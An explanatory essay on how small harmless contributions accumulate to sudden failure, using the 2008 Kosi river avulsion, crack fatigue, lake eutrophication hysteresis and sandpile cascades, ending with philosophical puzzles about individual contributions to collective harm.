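# How individually harmless contributions build up to a sudden catastrophe

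## What the pattern is, shown on a river that leaves its bed

Some disasters have no single large cause. Small additions, each harmless when it arrives, build up over years until the total passes a limit and the system fails suddenly. Sediment in a riverbed is a well-documented example. Each flood season leaves a layer of sand and silt a few centimetres thick, and after a few decades an ordinary flow sends the river out of its bed and across land where people had stopped expecting it. Computing power in artificial intelligence (AI) is a proposed example. Developers train successive models with more and more computation, and no single increase looks dangerous, but some people fear that the total will eventually give AI systems abilities that society cannot handle.

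Training compute is the total amount of calculation used to train an AI model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), each a single addition or multiplication of numbers with a decimal point. Capability is what the model can do, as measured by tests. It is unsettled whether growing compute could cause a sudden failure like a river leaving its bed. Rivers are better for learning the pattern because geologists have surveyed dozens that left their beds and have proposed a rule for when it happens.

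### The terms

A contribution is one addition to the build-up, harmless on its own. On a river, it is the sediment that one season leaves behind. Contributions add to a stock, a quantity that persists over time. The river's stock is the sediment lying in its channel, and the height of the bed shows how much there is. A drain is whatever removes part of the stock, such as a strong current that scours the bed, a dredger, or a small flood that carries silt over the banks onto the plain. If drains remove as much as contributions add, the stock does not grow, and the additions can continue forever without causing a catastrophe.

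The threshold is the level of the stock at which the system can fail suddenly, though a river may sit above its threshold for years before anything happens. A trigger sets off the failure, and it is often an ordinary event such as a seasonal high flow or a slumping bank. The margin is the remaining distance between the stock and the threshold, and the delay is the time between a contribution and the harm it helps cause. Sand that settled in 1965 and helped cause a flood in 2008 had a delay of 43 years. Some thresholds are also tipping points, past which the system's own feedback carries it to a different state. Some show hysteresis, meaning that the system returns only if the pressure falls well below the level at which it tipped.

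For compute, the contributions would most obviously be training runs, and the stock could be the computing capacity and know-how that outlast each run. Nobody has located a threshold. Legislators chose the compute thresholds in recent AI laws to decide which developers have extra duties, so those are a different kind of threshold.

### The Kosi flood of 18 August 2008

The Kosi (in Nepal, the Koshi) drains the stretch of the Himalaya that includes Everest and Kanchenjunga, leaves the mountains near Chatara in Nepal, and crosses the Indian state of Bihar to reach the Ganges. It carries an exceptional amount of sediment, about 101 million tonnes past Chatara in an average year, according to *Sediment management in the Koshi basin* (2021), a policy brief from ICIMOD, a research centre for the Himalayan region. The river drops much of this sediment on the plain, where the slope is gentler. Before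 the embankments were built, it also shifted sideways, by about 150 km in some 200 years, according to the *Bihar Kosi Flood (2008) Needs Assessment Report* (2010) from the Government of Bihar, the World Bank and the Bank's disaster-recovery facility, GFDRR.

After a major flood in 1953–54, the Indian government drew up a scheme to keep the river from changing course. It included a barrage (a low dam with gates) near the border, irrigation canals, and embankments on both sides of the river. There were more than 100 km of embankments downstream of the barrage and shorter ones upstream, called afflux embankments, to contain the water that the barrage backs up. Work on the embankments began in the 1950s, and the barrage and afflux embankments were complete in 1963.

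On 18 August 2008 the eastern afflux embankment gave way at Kusaha in Nepal, about 12 km upstream of the barrage. By ICIMOD's figure, the river was carrying 4,320 cubic metres of water a second, 15 per cent of the 28,500 that engineers had designed the embankment to withstand. The flow was only slightly above the August average and well below the mean annual flood, the peak of a typical year. *Effect of the barrage and embankments on flooding and channel avulsion* (Devkota, Crosato and Giri, 2012) puts the mean annual flood at about 7,000 cubic metres a second. It also gives the record flow at the Chatara gauge as 25,879 cubic metres a second in 1968, six times the flow of 2008. The embankments broke at five places in north Bihar in 1968, but Kusaha was not among them.

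The gap grew to 1.77 km, and some 80 to 85 per cent of the river went through it into an old course. *Catastrophic floods in Kosi catchment during August 2008*, a study of the weather at the time, identifies this as the course the Kosi followed from 1892 to 1921 and then abandoned. The old channel was far too small for the water, which moved south as a sheet 15 to 20 km wide and 150 km long. Parts of the area stayed under water for more than four months. Geologists call such a change of course an avulsion. Sinha (2009), in *The Great avulsion of Kosi on 18 August 2008*, gives the eastward shift as about 120 km and insists that the event was different in kind from a regular flood, although the press and many scientists treated it as one. After a regular flood the river returns to its bed, but most of the Kosi now had a new bed. Chakraborty et al. (2010) measure the shift as about 60 km, along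 a line drawn across their map. The figures presumably depend on where the line is drawn, but even 60 km is enormous for a single event.

Officially, the flood affected 3.3 million people in Bihar, killed about 493 and left 3,500 missing. It damaged or destroyed 236,632 houses there, and rescuers moved roughly a million people. Devkota and colleagues cite nearly 527 deaths, while Himal Southasian's *Why embankments won't solve Nepal's flood woes* gives over 400 for Bihar and several dozen more for Nepal. With 3,500 people missing, the official death toll is best taken as a minimum. Down To Earth's *Eighteen years after Kosi breach flood victims still await compensation and rehabilitation* (2026) reports that local organisations also say losses exceeded the official figures.

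### What the embankments did to the sediment

The Government of Bihar, World Bank and GFDRR record no significant flooding between 1963 and 2008 in the five districts that suffered most. The works that protected those districts also raised the riverbed.

A river without embankments gets rid of sediment in two ways. It spills over its banks in high water and leaves silt on the plain, and when a channel fills up it moves sideways into lower ground. Embankments prevent both. Over two centuries the Kosi had spread its sediment across a fan more than 100 km wide, but between the embankments the same load could settle only in a strip at most about 10 km wide. The water also slowed upstream of the barrage, and slower water drops more sediment. The river's sediment supply (the contributions) stayed the same, but the engineers had closed off a way for sediment to leave the channel (a drain).

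Bed surveys that Devkota and colleagues reproduce show that the bed upstream of the barrage site was falling from 1955 to 1962, by about 18 mm a year in the upper 27 km and 166 mm a year in the 15 km nearest the site. From 1963 to 1974 it rose by 123 mm a year in the upper reach and 107 mm a year in the lower one. This change coincides with the barrage and the afflux embankments, not with the earlier embankments downstream, so the barrage probably deserves much of the blame that people usually place on the embankments alone.

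A second line of evidence is the sediment budget, which compares what enters a stretch of river with what leaves it. Of the 101 million tonnes that pass Chatara each year, 81 million pass Birpur, at the barrage, so about 20 million tonnes settle between the two. *Basin-scale hydrology and sediment dynamics of the Kosi river* finds that a further 53 million tonnes a year settle downstream, between Birpur and Baltara. Down To Earth's *Why does Kosi river cause devastating floods so often?*, reporting on the same kind of calculation over 54 years, converts the upstream deposit into a rise of 5.33 cm a year, about half of what the surveys found. Part of the gap may come from the conversion, which assumes about 2.65 tonnes per cubic metre, the density of solid mineral grain. A real deposit takes up more room because it has water and air between the grains.

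Over the 45 years from 1963 to 2008, the lower rate gives a rise of 2.4 m and the higher rate 5.4 m. The stock in this case is physical, and anyone could have surveyed it with a boat and a weighted line, but its size just before the disaster is still uncertain by a factor of two. ICIMOD notes that only two stations in the basin have long-term records of sediment load.

Sinha, whose account Devkota and colleagues summarise, thought that by 2008 the river was possibly flowing higher than the land outside its embankments. If so, the embankments had held the Kosi in place after an unconfined river would have moved, which let more sediment build up than otherwise could have. This made the eventual failure worse in two ways. The water ran down on to lower ground, with no slope to return it to the river. It also reached people who had made few preparations after 45 years without flooding, as both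 the needs assessment and Chakraborty et al. remark.

The water carried away some of the stored sediment. Devkota and colleagues estimate from a 2009 survey that the breach scoured the bed by about 4.5 m over 25 km, removing 248 million cubic metres. The estimate is rough because no one had measured the bed just before the breach, so they projected its level from the older rate of rise. The water left sand up to three or four feet deep on fields in its path.

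### Sediment or neglect

Several official inquiries blamed people and hardly mentioned the riverbed. Business Standard's *Negligence caused Kosi floods in 2008* reported that a judicial commission under a retired chief justice of the Patna High Court blamed the negligence and apathy of the authorities responsible for flood protection, citing shoddy protection work and unheeded wireless messages before the breach. The state's auditor had reached a similar verdict. India Water Portal's *Kosi breach due to Bihar government's apathy* reported that local engineering divisions had proposed protection works at vulnerable points, including the one that later broke, but the Water Resources Department turned them down. Even Devkota and colleagues, who document the rising bed in more detail than anyone else cited here, call poor maintenance the direct cause, reasoning that such a small flow could not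 have broken a sound embankment.

The inquiries have a strong case that neglect was to blame in August 2008. A well-kept embankment at Kusaha would very probably have held that month, and the refused proposals show that engineers had already identified the site as needing work. But neglect does not explain why a modest flow was pressing on that bank. According to the needs assessment, uneven siltation had gradually pushed the current against the eastern embankment, and sandbanks had squeezed it into narrow, fast channels. Maps support this account. Around 1970 the river near Kusaha ran in three main channels across a width of about 10 km; by 2010 it occupied less than 4.5 km, on the eastern side. Neglect also does not explain why most of the river kept going once it was through the gap.

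The two accounts are compatible if we distinguish the stock from the threshold. Sediment raised the stock, while poor maintenance and unbuilt defences lowered the level at which the system could fail, so the margin shrank from both sides. Better maintenance would have delayed the failure, perhaps for a long time, but the bed would have kept rising behind the wall.

Two other findings suggest that sediment was a cause, but they are weaker evidence than they first appear. ICIMOD's map shows that several of the Kosi's past breaches lie at hotspots of siltation, but this is a correlation on one river. *Avulsion Threshold and Planform Dynamics of the Kosi River in North Bihar* (2014) computes an index of how prone each reach is to avulsion. It rates Kusaha as prone, but also several other reaches, and the calculation was made six years after the breach at Kusaha.

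### A rule for when rivers leave

A river that drops sediment builds a ridge and runs along the top of it. Geologists long tended to explain avulsion by either the height of this ridge or the steepness of its sides. Gearon, Martin and colleagues (2024) combined the two explanations in *Rules of river avulsion change downstream*. They collected 174 avulsions visible in satellite images since 1984. For the 58 with good enough data, they measured the ground beside the channel with satellite laser readings and elevation maps.

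Their rule uses two ratios. Superelevation, β, is the height of the ridge above the floodplain divided by the depth of the full channel. Gradient advantage, γ, is the slope down the side of the ridge divided by the slope of the channel. The link between them is shear stress, the drag of flowing water on the ground beneath it, which for steady flow equals the density of water times gravity times depth times slope. Water escaping down the side of the ridge can cut a new channel if its shear stress is large enough compared with the shear stress in the old one. Call the required multiple Λ. Density and gravity appear on both sides and cancel, which leaves

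βγ ≥ Λ.

A high ridge with gentle sides can therefore be as precarious as a low ridge with steep ones. The measurements fit this. Near mountain fronts, the avulsed rivers had β of 1 or more and γ near 1, while on deltas β fell below 0.1 in places and γ reached about 32. The product, Λ, varied much less than either factor, though it still ranged from 0.2 to 11 across the 58 rivers, with a median of 2.1.

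A hypothetical river illustrates what that spread means in years. Its channel is 5 m deep, and the sides of its ridge are three times as steep as the channel, so γ = 3. The top of the banks starts level with the floodplain, and the bed and banks rise together by 10 cm a year. After t years the ridge is 0.1t metres high, so β = 0.1t/5 = 0.02t and βγ = 0.06t. The river reaches its threshold when 0.06t = Λ, or after Λ/0.06 years.

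| Value of Λ | Height of the ridge at the threshold | Years until the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (lowest of the 58 rivers) | 0.33 m | 3 |
| 2.1 (median) | 3.5 m | 35 |
| 11 (highest) | 18.3 m | 183 |

People living beside this river would know that a threshold exists, what moves the river towards it, and that each year brings the river 0.06 closer. They would not know whether they had three years left or 183. After twenty years without an avulsion, βγ stands at 1.2, which rules out only a threshold below 1.2. About a quarter of the avulsions that Gearon and colleagues measured happened at values of 1 or less, so those twenty years exclude somewhat more than the most fragile quarter of cases and leave the rest possible.

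Holding γ fixed exaggerates the spread. If the sides of the ridge steepened in proportion to its height, βγ would grow with the square of time, and the longest wait would be about 7 times the shortest instead of 55 times. A survey of the river could narrow the range further, because the rule leaves out vegetation, sediment grain size and old channels on the floodplain, which all differ from river to river.

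The rule also takes no account of triggers. A river in the sample that left its bed at a value of 11 may have passed its threshold long before the right flood came, in which case the upper values reflect the wait for a flood as much as the threshold itself. All 58 rivers had avulsed, so the sample doesn't show how many other rivers at 2.1 or above have not. Gearon and colleagues also avoided avulsions that people had fairly clearly caused, so their median is not a sound basis for predicting when an embanked river like the Kosi will avulse. The mechanism still applies to the Kosi, because as the bed rises, the path out of the channel becomes easier for water to take relative to the path along it.

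### How the pattern differs from other kinds of harm

Kosi silt also does more gradual damage. It settles in the irrigation canals that start at the barrage, and reports from before 2008 described main and branch canals that had slowly lost capacity to it. This harm grows roughly in proportion to the amount of silt. Each additional load takes a little more water from the fields, farmers notice, and removing half the silt recovers about half the loss. On the invented river, by contrast, halving the yearly deposit would bring no visible benefit for decades, although it would move the median date from year 35 to year 70.

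A single large hazard also differs from a build-up. If the 1968 flow had come down the river in 2008 and poured over a sound embankment, the cause would have been as large as the effect, and the lessons would have been about forecasting and higher walls. Higher walls can be the wrong remedy for a build-up, since they may only make room for more sediment. The Kosi broke out at 15 per cent of the design flow, so investigators looking only for an exceptional flood would have found nothing to explain the disaster.

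The pattern is harder to distinguish from a chance coincidence of faults. Suppose three safeguards fail independently, each on one day in a hundred. All three will be down together on one day in a million, and those odds will be the same in thirty years. Nothing accumulates, and repairing any one of the three removes the danger for as long as the repair lasts. In a build-up, the odds worsen every year even if every safeguard stays as good as it was. Real disasters mix the two. At Kusaha, messages were ignored, repairs were refused and, according to one account that Devkota and colleagues cite, barrage gates opened late. These faults coincided by chance, but the riverbed had also been rising for 45 years.

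Engineers closed the breach and put the river back between its embankments, at a cost of 1.14 billion rupees. If a coincidence of faults had caused the breach, that repair would have removed the danger. But the flood had done more than the repair to make the Kosi safer, by scouring out about 4.5 m of sediment, and the river is filling that space again. At a deposit of about 10 cm a year, Devkota and colleagues expect the space to fill in 40 to 50 years, which puts the next breach under ordinary flows around the 2050s, or sooner if an extreme flood comes first. In August 2026, on the eighteenth anniversary, campaigners in Bihar told Down To Earth that the bed was still rising.

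## Three kinds of threshold

Other systems reach their limits differently from a riverbed filling with silt. A crack in a metal part lengthens a little each time the part bears a load, until the part snaps. A lake takes in fertiliser for years, turns green, and stays green after farmers cut back. Most grains added to a heap of sand cause little movement, but occasionally one brings down a large part of the heap. Engineers, ecologists and physicists have a simple model for each of these. The models differ in how long the delay is, whether anyone can undo the damage, and what the last contribution does.

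### A fixed limit

Metal can break under a load it has carried a million times before, which engineers call fatigue. A tiny crack forms, and every cycle of loading and unloading pulls it open and makes it slightly longer. The length of the crack is the stock, which never shrinks because metal does not repair itself, and the growth in one cycle is the contribution.

Engineers estimate the growth in each cycle with the Paris law:

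da/dN = C(ΔK)^m.

Here a is the length of the crack, N is the number of load cycles, and C and m are constants measured for each material. ΔK, the stress intensity range, measures how much the stress near the tip of the crack varies in each cycle. It is proportional to the load and to the square root of the crack's length, so the same load makes a longer crack grow faster. Total Materia, a materials data company, gives m as 3 to 4 for most engineering materials, with observed values from 2.3 to 6.7.

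Take m = 4 and a load that never changes. The fourth power of a square root is a square, so the law becomes da/dN = ka², where the constant k absorbs everything except the crack's length. Integrating gives the number of cycles that the crack needs to grow from a₁ to a₂:

N = (1/k)(1/a₁ − 1/a₂).

If a crack starts at 1 mm and the part breaks when the crack reaches 20 mm, the part's life is proportional to 1/1 − 1/20 = 0.95. The time the crack takes to grow from 1 to 2 mm is proportional to 1/1 − 1/2 = 0.5, which is about 53 per cent of that life.

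| Growth of the crack | Share of the part's life |
|---|---|
| 1 to 2 mm | 52.6% |
| 2 to 5 mm | 31.6% |
| 5 to 10 mm | 10.5% |
| 10 to 20 mm | 5.3% |

If the whole life is 950,000 cycles, each cycle adds a millionth of a millimetre at the start and 400 times as much just before the end. The exponent, m, strongly affects how long each stage takes. With m = 3, the first millimetre of growth takes 38 per cent of the life and the last ten millimetres take 12 per cent. With m = 6.7, they take 80 per cent and 0.4 per cent. In all these cases the crack is short for most of the time, and Engineers Edge, an engineering reference site, describes the same pattern in typical test data.

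The part breaks when the stress intensity at the peak of a cycle reaches the metal's fracture toughness, which is its resistance to a running crack. The metal and the load fix the critical crack length at which this happens, and the crack's growth does not change that limit. The critical length is inversely proportional to the square of the load, so doubling the usual load would break this part at 5 mm instead of 20 mm. The crack reaches 5 mm only after 84 per cent of the part's life. Until then the part would survive even a double load, and an owner who saw this might wrongly conclude that it was sound.

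The peak load in the last cycle is the same as in the first. *Fatigue Crack Growth and Life Prediction*, from Engineering Library, says that the crack reaches its critical size under this last peak load and catastrophic failure follows. The last cycle is therefore both a contribution and the trigger, whereas on the Kosi these were different things.

The delay between a cycle early in the part's life and the part's failure is nearly the whole life. Engineers can calculate this delay more accurately than anyone can for a river, because they can test many specimens of the same metal until they break. But a load 10 per cent above the assumed one shortens the life by about a third, and real cracks depart from the Paris law in several regimes, so engineers add safety factors and inspect. Engineers Edge describes the usual design rule, which is that a crack must not be able to reach critical size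 between inspections.

Repairing or replacing the part before it breaks removes the danger completely. Once it has broken, reducing the load achieves nothing, and the part has to be replaced. Raising the limit also helps little, because when a stock grows faster the larger it is, nearly all the time to be gained is at the beginning. A tougher metal that broke when the crack reached 40 mm instead of 20 mm would last less than 3 per cent longer, whereas starting with a crack of 0.5 mm instead of 1 mm would about double the part's life.

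### A tipping point

Clear shallow lakes usually have plants growing on the bottom, along with water fleas and other small animals that eat algae. When fertiliser and sewage bring in phosphorus, algae multiply and cloud the water. Light no longer reaches the bottom, so the plants die and the water fleas disappear with them, which leaves fewer animals to eat the growing mass of algae.

The mud adds a second feedback. Phosphorus settles on the lake bed year after year, and at first the mud holds nearly all of it. Gromov and Upmann (2021) explain in *Dynamics and Economics of Shallow Lakes* that once the phosphorus level in the water passes a certain point, the mud releases phosphorus rapidly, and the release then levels off. Past contributions that seemed to be gone for good therefore return when the level is already high, and raise it further.

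Carpenter, Ludwig and Brock (1999), in *Management of eutrophication for lakes subject to potentially irreversible change*, introduced the model that ecologists and economists have used since. (Eutrophication is the over-fertilising of water.) Mäler, Xepapadeas and de Zeeuw (2000), in *The Economics of Shallow Lakes*, write it as

dx/dt = a − bx + x²/(1 + x²).

The stock x is the phosphorus in the algae, a is the input from outside, and bx is the drain through settling and outflow. The last term is the release from the mud. It is close to zero when x is small, reaches half its maximum at x = 1, and flattens out above that. All quantities are scaled, so they have no units.

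When b = 0.52 and the input increases slowly, x rises to about 0.31 and the lake stays clear until the input reaches about 0.074. Above that value no clear state can last. The mud releases phosphorus faster than the drain removes it, and x climbs to about 1.44, more than four times its earlier level. This is a tipping point because the lake's own feedback causes most of the rise in x once the input has passed 0.074. If the farmers then cut the input to 0.07, the lake stays turbid. It recovers only when the input falls below about 0.020, nearly three quarters below the tipping point.

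Between 0.020 and 0.074 the lake can be either clear or turbid, and its history decides which. How severe this hysteresis is depends on b:

| Value of b | Input at which the lake tips | Input below which it recovers | Cut needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.102 | 0.090 | 12% |
| 0.52 | 0.074 | 0.020 | 73% |
| 0.50 | 0.067 | none | no cut is enough |

At b = 0.5 or below, the release from the mud can keep the lake turbid even if nothing more comes in from outside. Mäler and colleagues note that only a change in b can then restore the lake, for example by releasing certain fish to change the food web. A small difference in b can therefore determine whether a modest cut in outside inputs is enough to restore a lake or even a complete cut would fail, and estimates of the constants vary considerably from lake to lake.

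The contributions can also lower b. In the scaled model, b is proportional to the loss rate divided by the maximum release from the mud, so b is lower when the mud can release more phosphorus. According to lecture slides from ICTP, a physics research centre in Trieste, the clear state becomes less resilient and the turbid state more resilient as phosphorus builds up in the mud. A lake that could once have recovered easily from turning turbid may be unable to recover some decades later, even if its water has stayed clear the whole time.

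The delay depends on how far the input exceeds the tipping value. Suppose that the phosphorus in the water would halve every year if no more came from outside or from the mud, and that the input to a lake with b = 0.52 is exactly at the tipping value. If the input then rises by 1 per cent and stays at the new level, the equation implies that x takes about 65 years to climb from 0.31 to 1. In the first 40 years it rises by only about a fifth. If the input rises by 10 per cent instead, the climb takes about 21 years.

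This slow start leaves time to act. At a steady input of 0.05, the same lake has two lasting states, a clear one at x = 0.13 and a turbid one at x = 1.31, with the boundary between them at x = 0.58. If farmers cut the input to 0.05 in year 40, the lake would return to the clear state, but the same cut in year 65 would leave it turbid. A single storm could also trigger the change from clear to turbid by washing in enough phosphorus to carry x from 0.13 past 0.58, even if the regular input never changed.

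The last contribution may be very small, but removing it later does not bring the clear water back. Mäler and colleagues assume b = 0.6 and a particular balance between the value of farming and the value of clean water, and find that the best steady input is 0.1, only 2 per cent below the tipping value. If two communities share the lake and each pursues its own interest, their total input can settle at 0.1012, less than 1 per cent below the tipping value, with the lake still clear. It can also settle at 0.2108, with the lake turbid and both communities much worse off. To return to 0.1 with clear water, they would first have to reduce the input to 0.0898.

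Real lakes broadly support the model. Janse, de Senerpont Domis and colleagues write in *Critical phosphorus loading of different types of shallow lakes* that the phosphorus load at which a lake clears is often lower than the load at which it turned turbid. At Shagawa Lake in Minnesota, a treatment plant built in 1973 cut the phosphorus entering the lake from outside by 80 per cent. According to Meyers's entry for the Resilience Alliance, a research network that studies such shifts, the lake had not recovered by 1981 because its sediment was still releasing phosphorus. Eight years is too short to show that the lake was stuck, though, because a lake that was slowly recovering while its sediment released a large store of phosphorus would have looked the same.

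### A cascade

The lake model describes the whole system with one number, but many systems have parts that can fail separately and pass their load on to their neighbours. Bak, Tang and Wiesenfeld (1987) proposed a model of such systems in *Self-Organized Criticality*. It became known as the sandpile model, although it uses a grid of numbers and omits nearly all the properties of real sand.

Each square of the grid holds some grains, and someone adds one grain at a time. A square that reaches four grains topples, sending one grain to each of its four neighbours. This may bring a neighbour to four, so that it topples too. Grains pushed over the edge of the grid are lost. Someone adds the next grain only after the toppling stops, when every square holds three or fewer.

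Here is a grid of nine squares, before and after one grain lands in the centre:

| Before | After |
|---|---|
| 3 3 1 | 1 1 2 |
| 3 3 2 | 1 2 3 |
| 0 2 1 | 1 3 1 |

The centre topples and sets off the square above it and the square to its left, and these set off the top left corner. Four squares topple and four grains go over the edge. The same slide would have followed if the grain had landed on any of the four squares holding 3. On any of the other five, it would only have raised that square by one. A second grain dropped in the centre after the slide also causes no toppling.

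On larger grids the slides come in all sizes up to the size of the grid. Bak and colleagues counted slides on a 50 by 50 grid and found that their frequency followed a power law with an exponent of about 0.98. A slide of exactly 200 squares was about half as common as one of exactly 100, and the same ratio held between 20 and 10, so there was no typical size. Materials at a critical point behave in the same way, such as a magnet at the temperature where it is about to lose its magnetism. An experimenter must set that temperature carefully, but the sandpile reaches its critical state through the slow addition of grains alone, which is why Bak and colleagues called it self-organised.

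*25 Years of Self-Organized Criticality* (Watkins, Pruessner and colleagues, 2015) reports that the average square in a critical pile holds 2.125 grains, well below its maximum of 3, so not every square is about to topple. Whether a slide spreads depends on how the full squares connect, which is almost impossible to tell from the total number of grains. Over the long run, slides carry one grain off the pile for every grain that arrives, so the total doesn't keep growing. Somebody who watched for the total to near a limit would see it hover around the same level before small slides and large ones.

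On a finite grid, the edge ensures that every slide stops. Mathematicians had long been unable to say whether a slide must also stop on a grid without edges. Bou-Rabee (2026) proved in *Sandpile avalanches in two dimensions are finite* that with probability 1 it does. Earlier work had already shown that the average reach of a slide is infinite. Both results can hold because very large slides, though rare, are common enough to make the average infinite. Physicists have predicted, without a full proof, that the chance of a slide reaching beyond a distance M falls as one over the square root of M. If so, slides that reach a hundred times further are only ten times rarer, and the largest slide on record is a poor guide to how large a slide can be.

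In this model, the delay varies from grain to grain. One grain may go over the edge in the slide it starts, while another lies still through thousands of additions before it takes part in a slide. The pile itself needs no repair after a slide, because ordinary additions return it to a similar state, though things in the slide's path might. The grain that starts a slide is identical to the others, and what follows depends on where and when it lands. Without it, the next grain to land on the same cluster of full squares would have started a slide.

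### Real piles and real disasters

Bak and colleagues suggested that their idea might underlie patterns in many systems besides sandpiles that slowly take in energy and release it. If many disasters worked like the sandpile, looking for a cause as large as the disaster would often be pointless, because small and large events would begin in the same way.

Real sand gave ambiguous results, so physicists tried other grains. Frette, Christensen, Malthe-Sørenssen and colleagues built piles of rice and found that long grains behaved as the model predicts but rounder ones did not (*Avalanche dynamics in a pile of rice*, 1996). They concluded that the behaviour depends on how the grains lose energy as they move, and is less universal than its discoverers had supposed.

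Duplat, Douin and colleagues (2026), in *OFC-like Behavior in Experimental Granular Piles*, dropped steel beads one by one onto a pile between two glass plates. They photographed the pile after each bead and counted how many beads had moved. They did this first with smooth beads and then with the same beads roughened in acid, using more than 55,000 beads in each run. In both runs, about 8,000 beads landed without setting off a slide, and the largest slides moved about a quarter of the pile. The slide sizes followed a power law, and its exponent rose from 1.58 to 1.83 with the rough beads, which means that large slides became rarer, though the largest were no smaller.

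They also tried to forecast slides of more than 100 beads from the shape and packing of the pile and from recent changes in both. When they tested their program on equal numbers of large and small slides, it was right 59.8 per cent of the time for smooth beads and 55.9 per cent for rough ones, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. This modest success matters for theory because a pile that was always critical would always be ready for a slide of any size, so its structure would be of little use in forecasting. Duplat and colleagues infer that the pile moves towards the critical state and away from it again, and that in many of its arrangements it cannot produce a slide across the whole system.

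The forecast is nearly useless as a warning system, though. Suppose that 50 drops in 1,000 cause a large slide, and that the program is right 60 per cent of the time both for those drops and for the other 950. It will give 30 correct warnings and 380 false ones.

The evidence is weaker for disasters outside the laboratory. Earthquakes are the best-known candidate. Their sizes follow a power law, and strain builds up slowly and is released quickly. But a power law alone is weak evidence, since many other processes produce one. Watkins and colleagues write that, apart from computer models, there is no unquestioned evidence for any of the main claims about self-organised criticality in nature. They say the narrowest claim, that some systems tune themselves to a critical point, is gaining support, but they reject broad ones, such as the claim that all power laws arise this way.

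Despite the dispute, laboratory experiments with steel beads do establish the more modest claim that identical additions to a pile can have effects that differ by a factor of hundreds, even if the pile isn't exactly critical. Whether a given society, market or power grid shares this property depends on how its parts are connected, and the sandpile model can't be used to settle that question.

### How to tell which kind is at hand

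A reader who suspects a dangerous build-up can start by looking at any earlier failures of the same system. A cascade is likely if similar small disturbances have led to failures of very different sizes, with many small failures for each large one. The reader can then check whether a part that fails puts more load on the parts next to it. If it doesn't, the failures may have varied in size only because the disturbances did.

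If the system instead fails as a whole or not at all, the next question is whether it would recover if the pressure returned to just below the level at which it failed. A lake without hysteresis would clear up. If the system would stay failed, the question is then whether an active process keeps it that way. In a turbid lake, the mud keeps releasing phosphorus and the algae keep shading out the plants, so people can look for a way to interrupt the process. A broken axle has passed a fixed limit and can only be replaced, because no process is keeping it broken. By this test the Kosi had a tipping point, since most of the river kept to its new course after the flow had passed.

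For many systems, the test can only be a thought experiment or rely on evidence from something similar. Engineers can break hundreds of specimens and physicists can rebuild a pile in an afternoon, but a system that exists in a single copy has no earlier failures to study. The answer then depends on how well people understand the mechanism, and people who assume different mechanisms will expect different kinds of failure.

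Some build-ups fit none of the three models. Gromov and Upmann describe lakes that are fully reversible, which in the equation means b above about 0.65. With b = 0.66, raising the input from 0.130 to 0.132 lifts x from 0.50 to 0.65, and lowering the input again brings x back down along the same path. People on the shore might well call this a tipping point, because they would see a sharp change from a tiny cause.

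Other systems recover very slowly even though they have not tipped. Farm soils hold phosphorus from decades of fertiliser, and rain carries it into lakes long after farmers have stopped adding more. *Study shows eutrophic lakes may not recover for a millennium*, from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, reports the ecologist Stephen Carpenter's view that this kind of damage is not reversible without substantial changes in how people manage the soil. Because the soil holds so much phosphorus and loses it so slowly, the damage to a lake can look irreversible to everyone now alive even if the lake itself has no hysteresis.

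Some systems combine more than one kind of threshold. An ageing aircraft can have many small cracks along a row of rivets, each well short of its own critical length. When two join, the remaining metal must carry more load, and neighbouring cracks grow faster or join in turn. A set of fixed limits then becomes a cascade. Satellite debris may combine a cascade with a tipping point, since fragments from one collision can cause further collisions even if nobody launches any more satellites.

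## In what sense is each contribution harmless?

When a lake turns green, each farmer on its shore can usually say, correctly, that it would have turned green without his fertiliser. Whether this excuses him depends on what "harmless" means. The word has at least four meanings here:

- Nobody can notice the contribution's effect.
- The contribution has no effect at the margin. Given what everyone else did, the outcome would have been the same without it.
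- The contribution carries no expected harm, which is the size of each possible loss multiplied by its probability, all added up.
- The contribution would do no harm if everyone else abstained.

An example from *Do I Make a Difference?* by the philosopher Shelly Kagan (2011) shows how these senses can differ. A village lives off a small lake, where 100 anglers each have a permitted catch and could each take one fish more (the numbers here are invented). If 60 or more of them do, the fish population crashes and the village loses 6,000 fish that it would have caught later. The anglers know there is a limit, but as far as they can tell, it is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 100. Each therefore has one chance in 100 of taking the fish that triggers the crash, and the expected loss from taking an extra fish is 6,000/100 = 60 fish.

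| Situation | Effect of one extra fish at the margin | Expected loss from it |
|---|---|---|
| 75 anglers take an extra fish without knowing the limit | none | 60 fish |
| Exactly 60 anglers take one without knowing the limit | 6,000 fish | 60 fish |
| An angler takes one knowing that the limit is 60 and that 75 others will do the same | none | none |

In all three situations, nobody could notice the effect of catching one particular fish, and catching one extra fish would have done no harm if the other 99 anglers had kept to their catch.

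Marginal effects don't add up to the damage. When 75 anglers take an extra fish, their marginal effects add up to zero, although the village loses 6,000 fish. When exactly 60 do, any one of them could have prevented the crash by abstaining, so their marginal effects add up to 360,000 fish, 60 times the real loss. Expected losses do add up to the damage if all 100 anglers take an extra fish, since the expected loss from each is 60 fish and the total is 6,000.

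A contribution to a build-up is by definition harmless on its own, so every contributor can truthfully say that he would have done no harm if the others had abstained. But the others do not abstain, and philosophers disagree about the other three meanings.

### Beans, switches and drops of water

In Jonathan Glover's 1975 paper *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*, bandits raid a village and each eats one villager's plate of baked beans. A week later they return and each takes a single bean from every plate, which leaves the villagers as hungry as they were the week before. Futility Closet's *Bean Counting* (2013) quotes Glover's ending, in which the bandits leave with all the beans, pleased that none of them has noticeably harmed anyone.

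Glover's answer was a Principle of Divisibility. If a harm is too small to notice, we should count it as a fraction of a noticeable harm rather than as zero. Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021), a set of course notes, applies this to 100 bandits and 100 plates of 100 beans. Each bandit takes 100 beans in either raid, so each does the harm of one lost lunch.

Dividing the damage into shares is less convincing when there is a threshold. If 75 anglers cause the crash, each one's share is 80 fish, but an angler who had abstained would have saved none of them. Kagan repeats an example from Derek Parfit in which five people together save 25 lives, although four of them would have been enough. If we credit each with an equal share of five lives, the fifth person would seem to do better by staying with the group than by leaving to save someone else who will otherwise die, which is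 plainly wrong. Shares may be a fair way to divide blame afterwards, but they don't measure what abstaining would change.

Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) has two cases that philosophers still argue about. One is the Harmless Torturers. In Kagan's version, a thousand people each control one switch on a machine attached to a victim. He feels nothing when every switch is off and is in agony when all of them are on, but each switch raises the current too little for him to feel the difference. The other case is Drops of Water, which Barnett's *No Free Lunch* (2018) takes from a retelling by Julia Nefsky. Ten thousand people each have a pint of water to pour into a cart, and the driver will share the water equally among ten thousand men suffering from thirst in a desert. One pint gives each man an extra ten-thousandth of a pint, about a drop, which seems too little to change how anyone feels.

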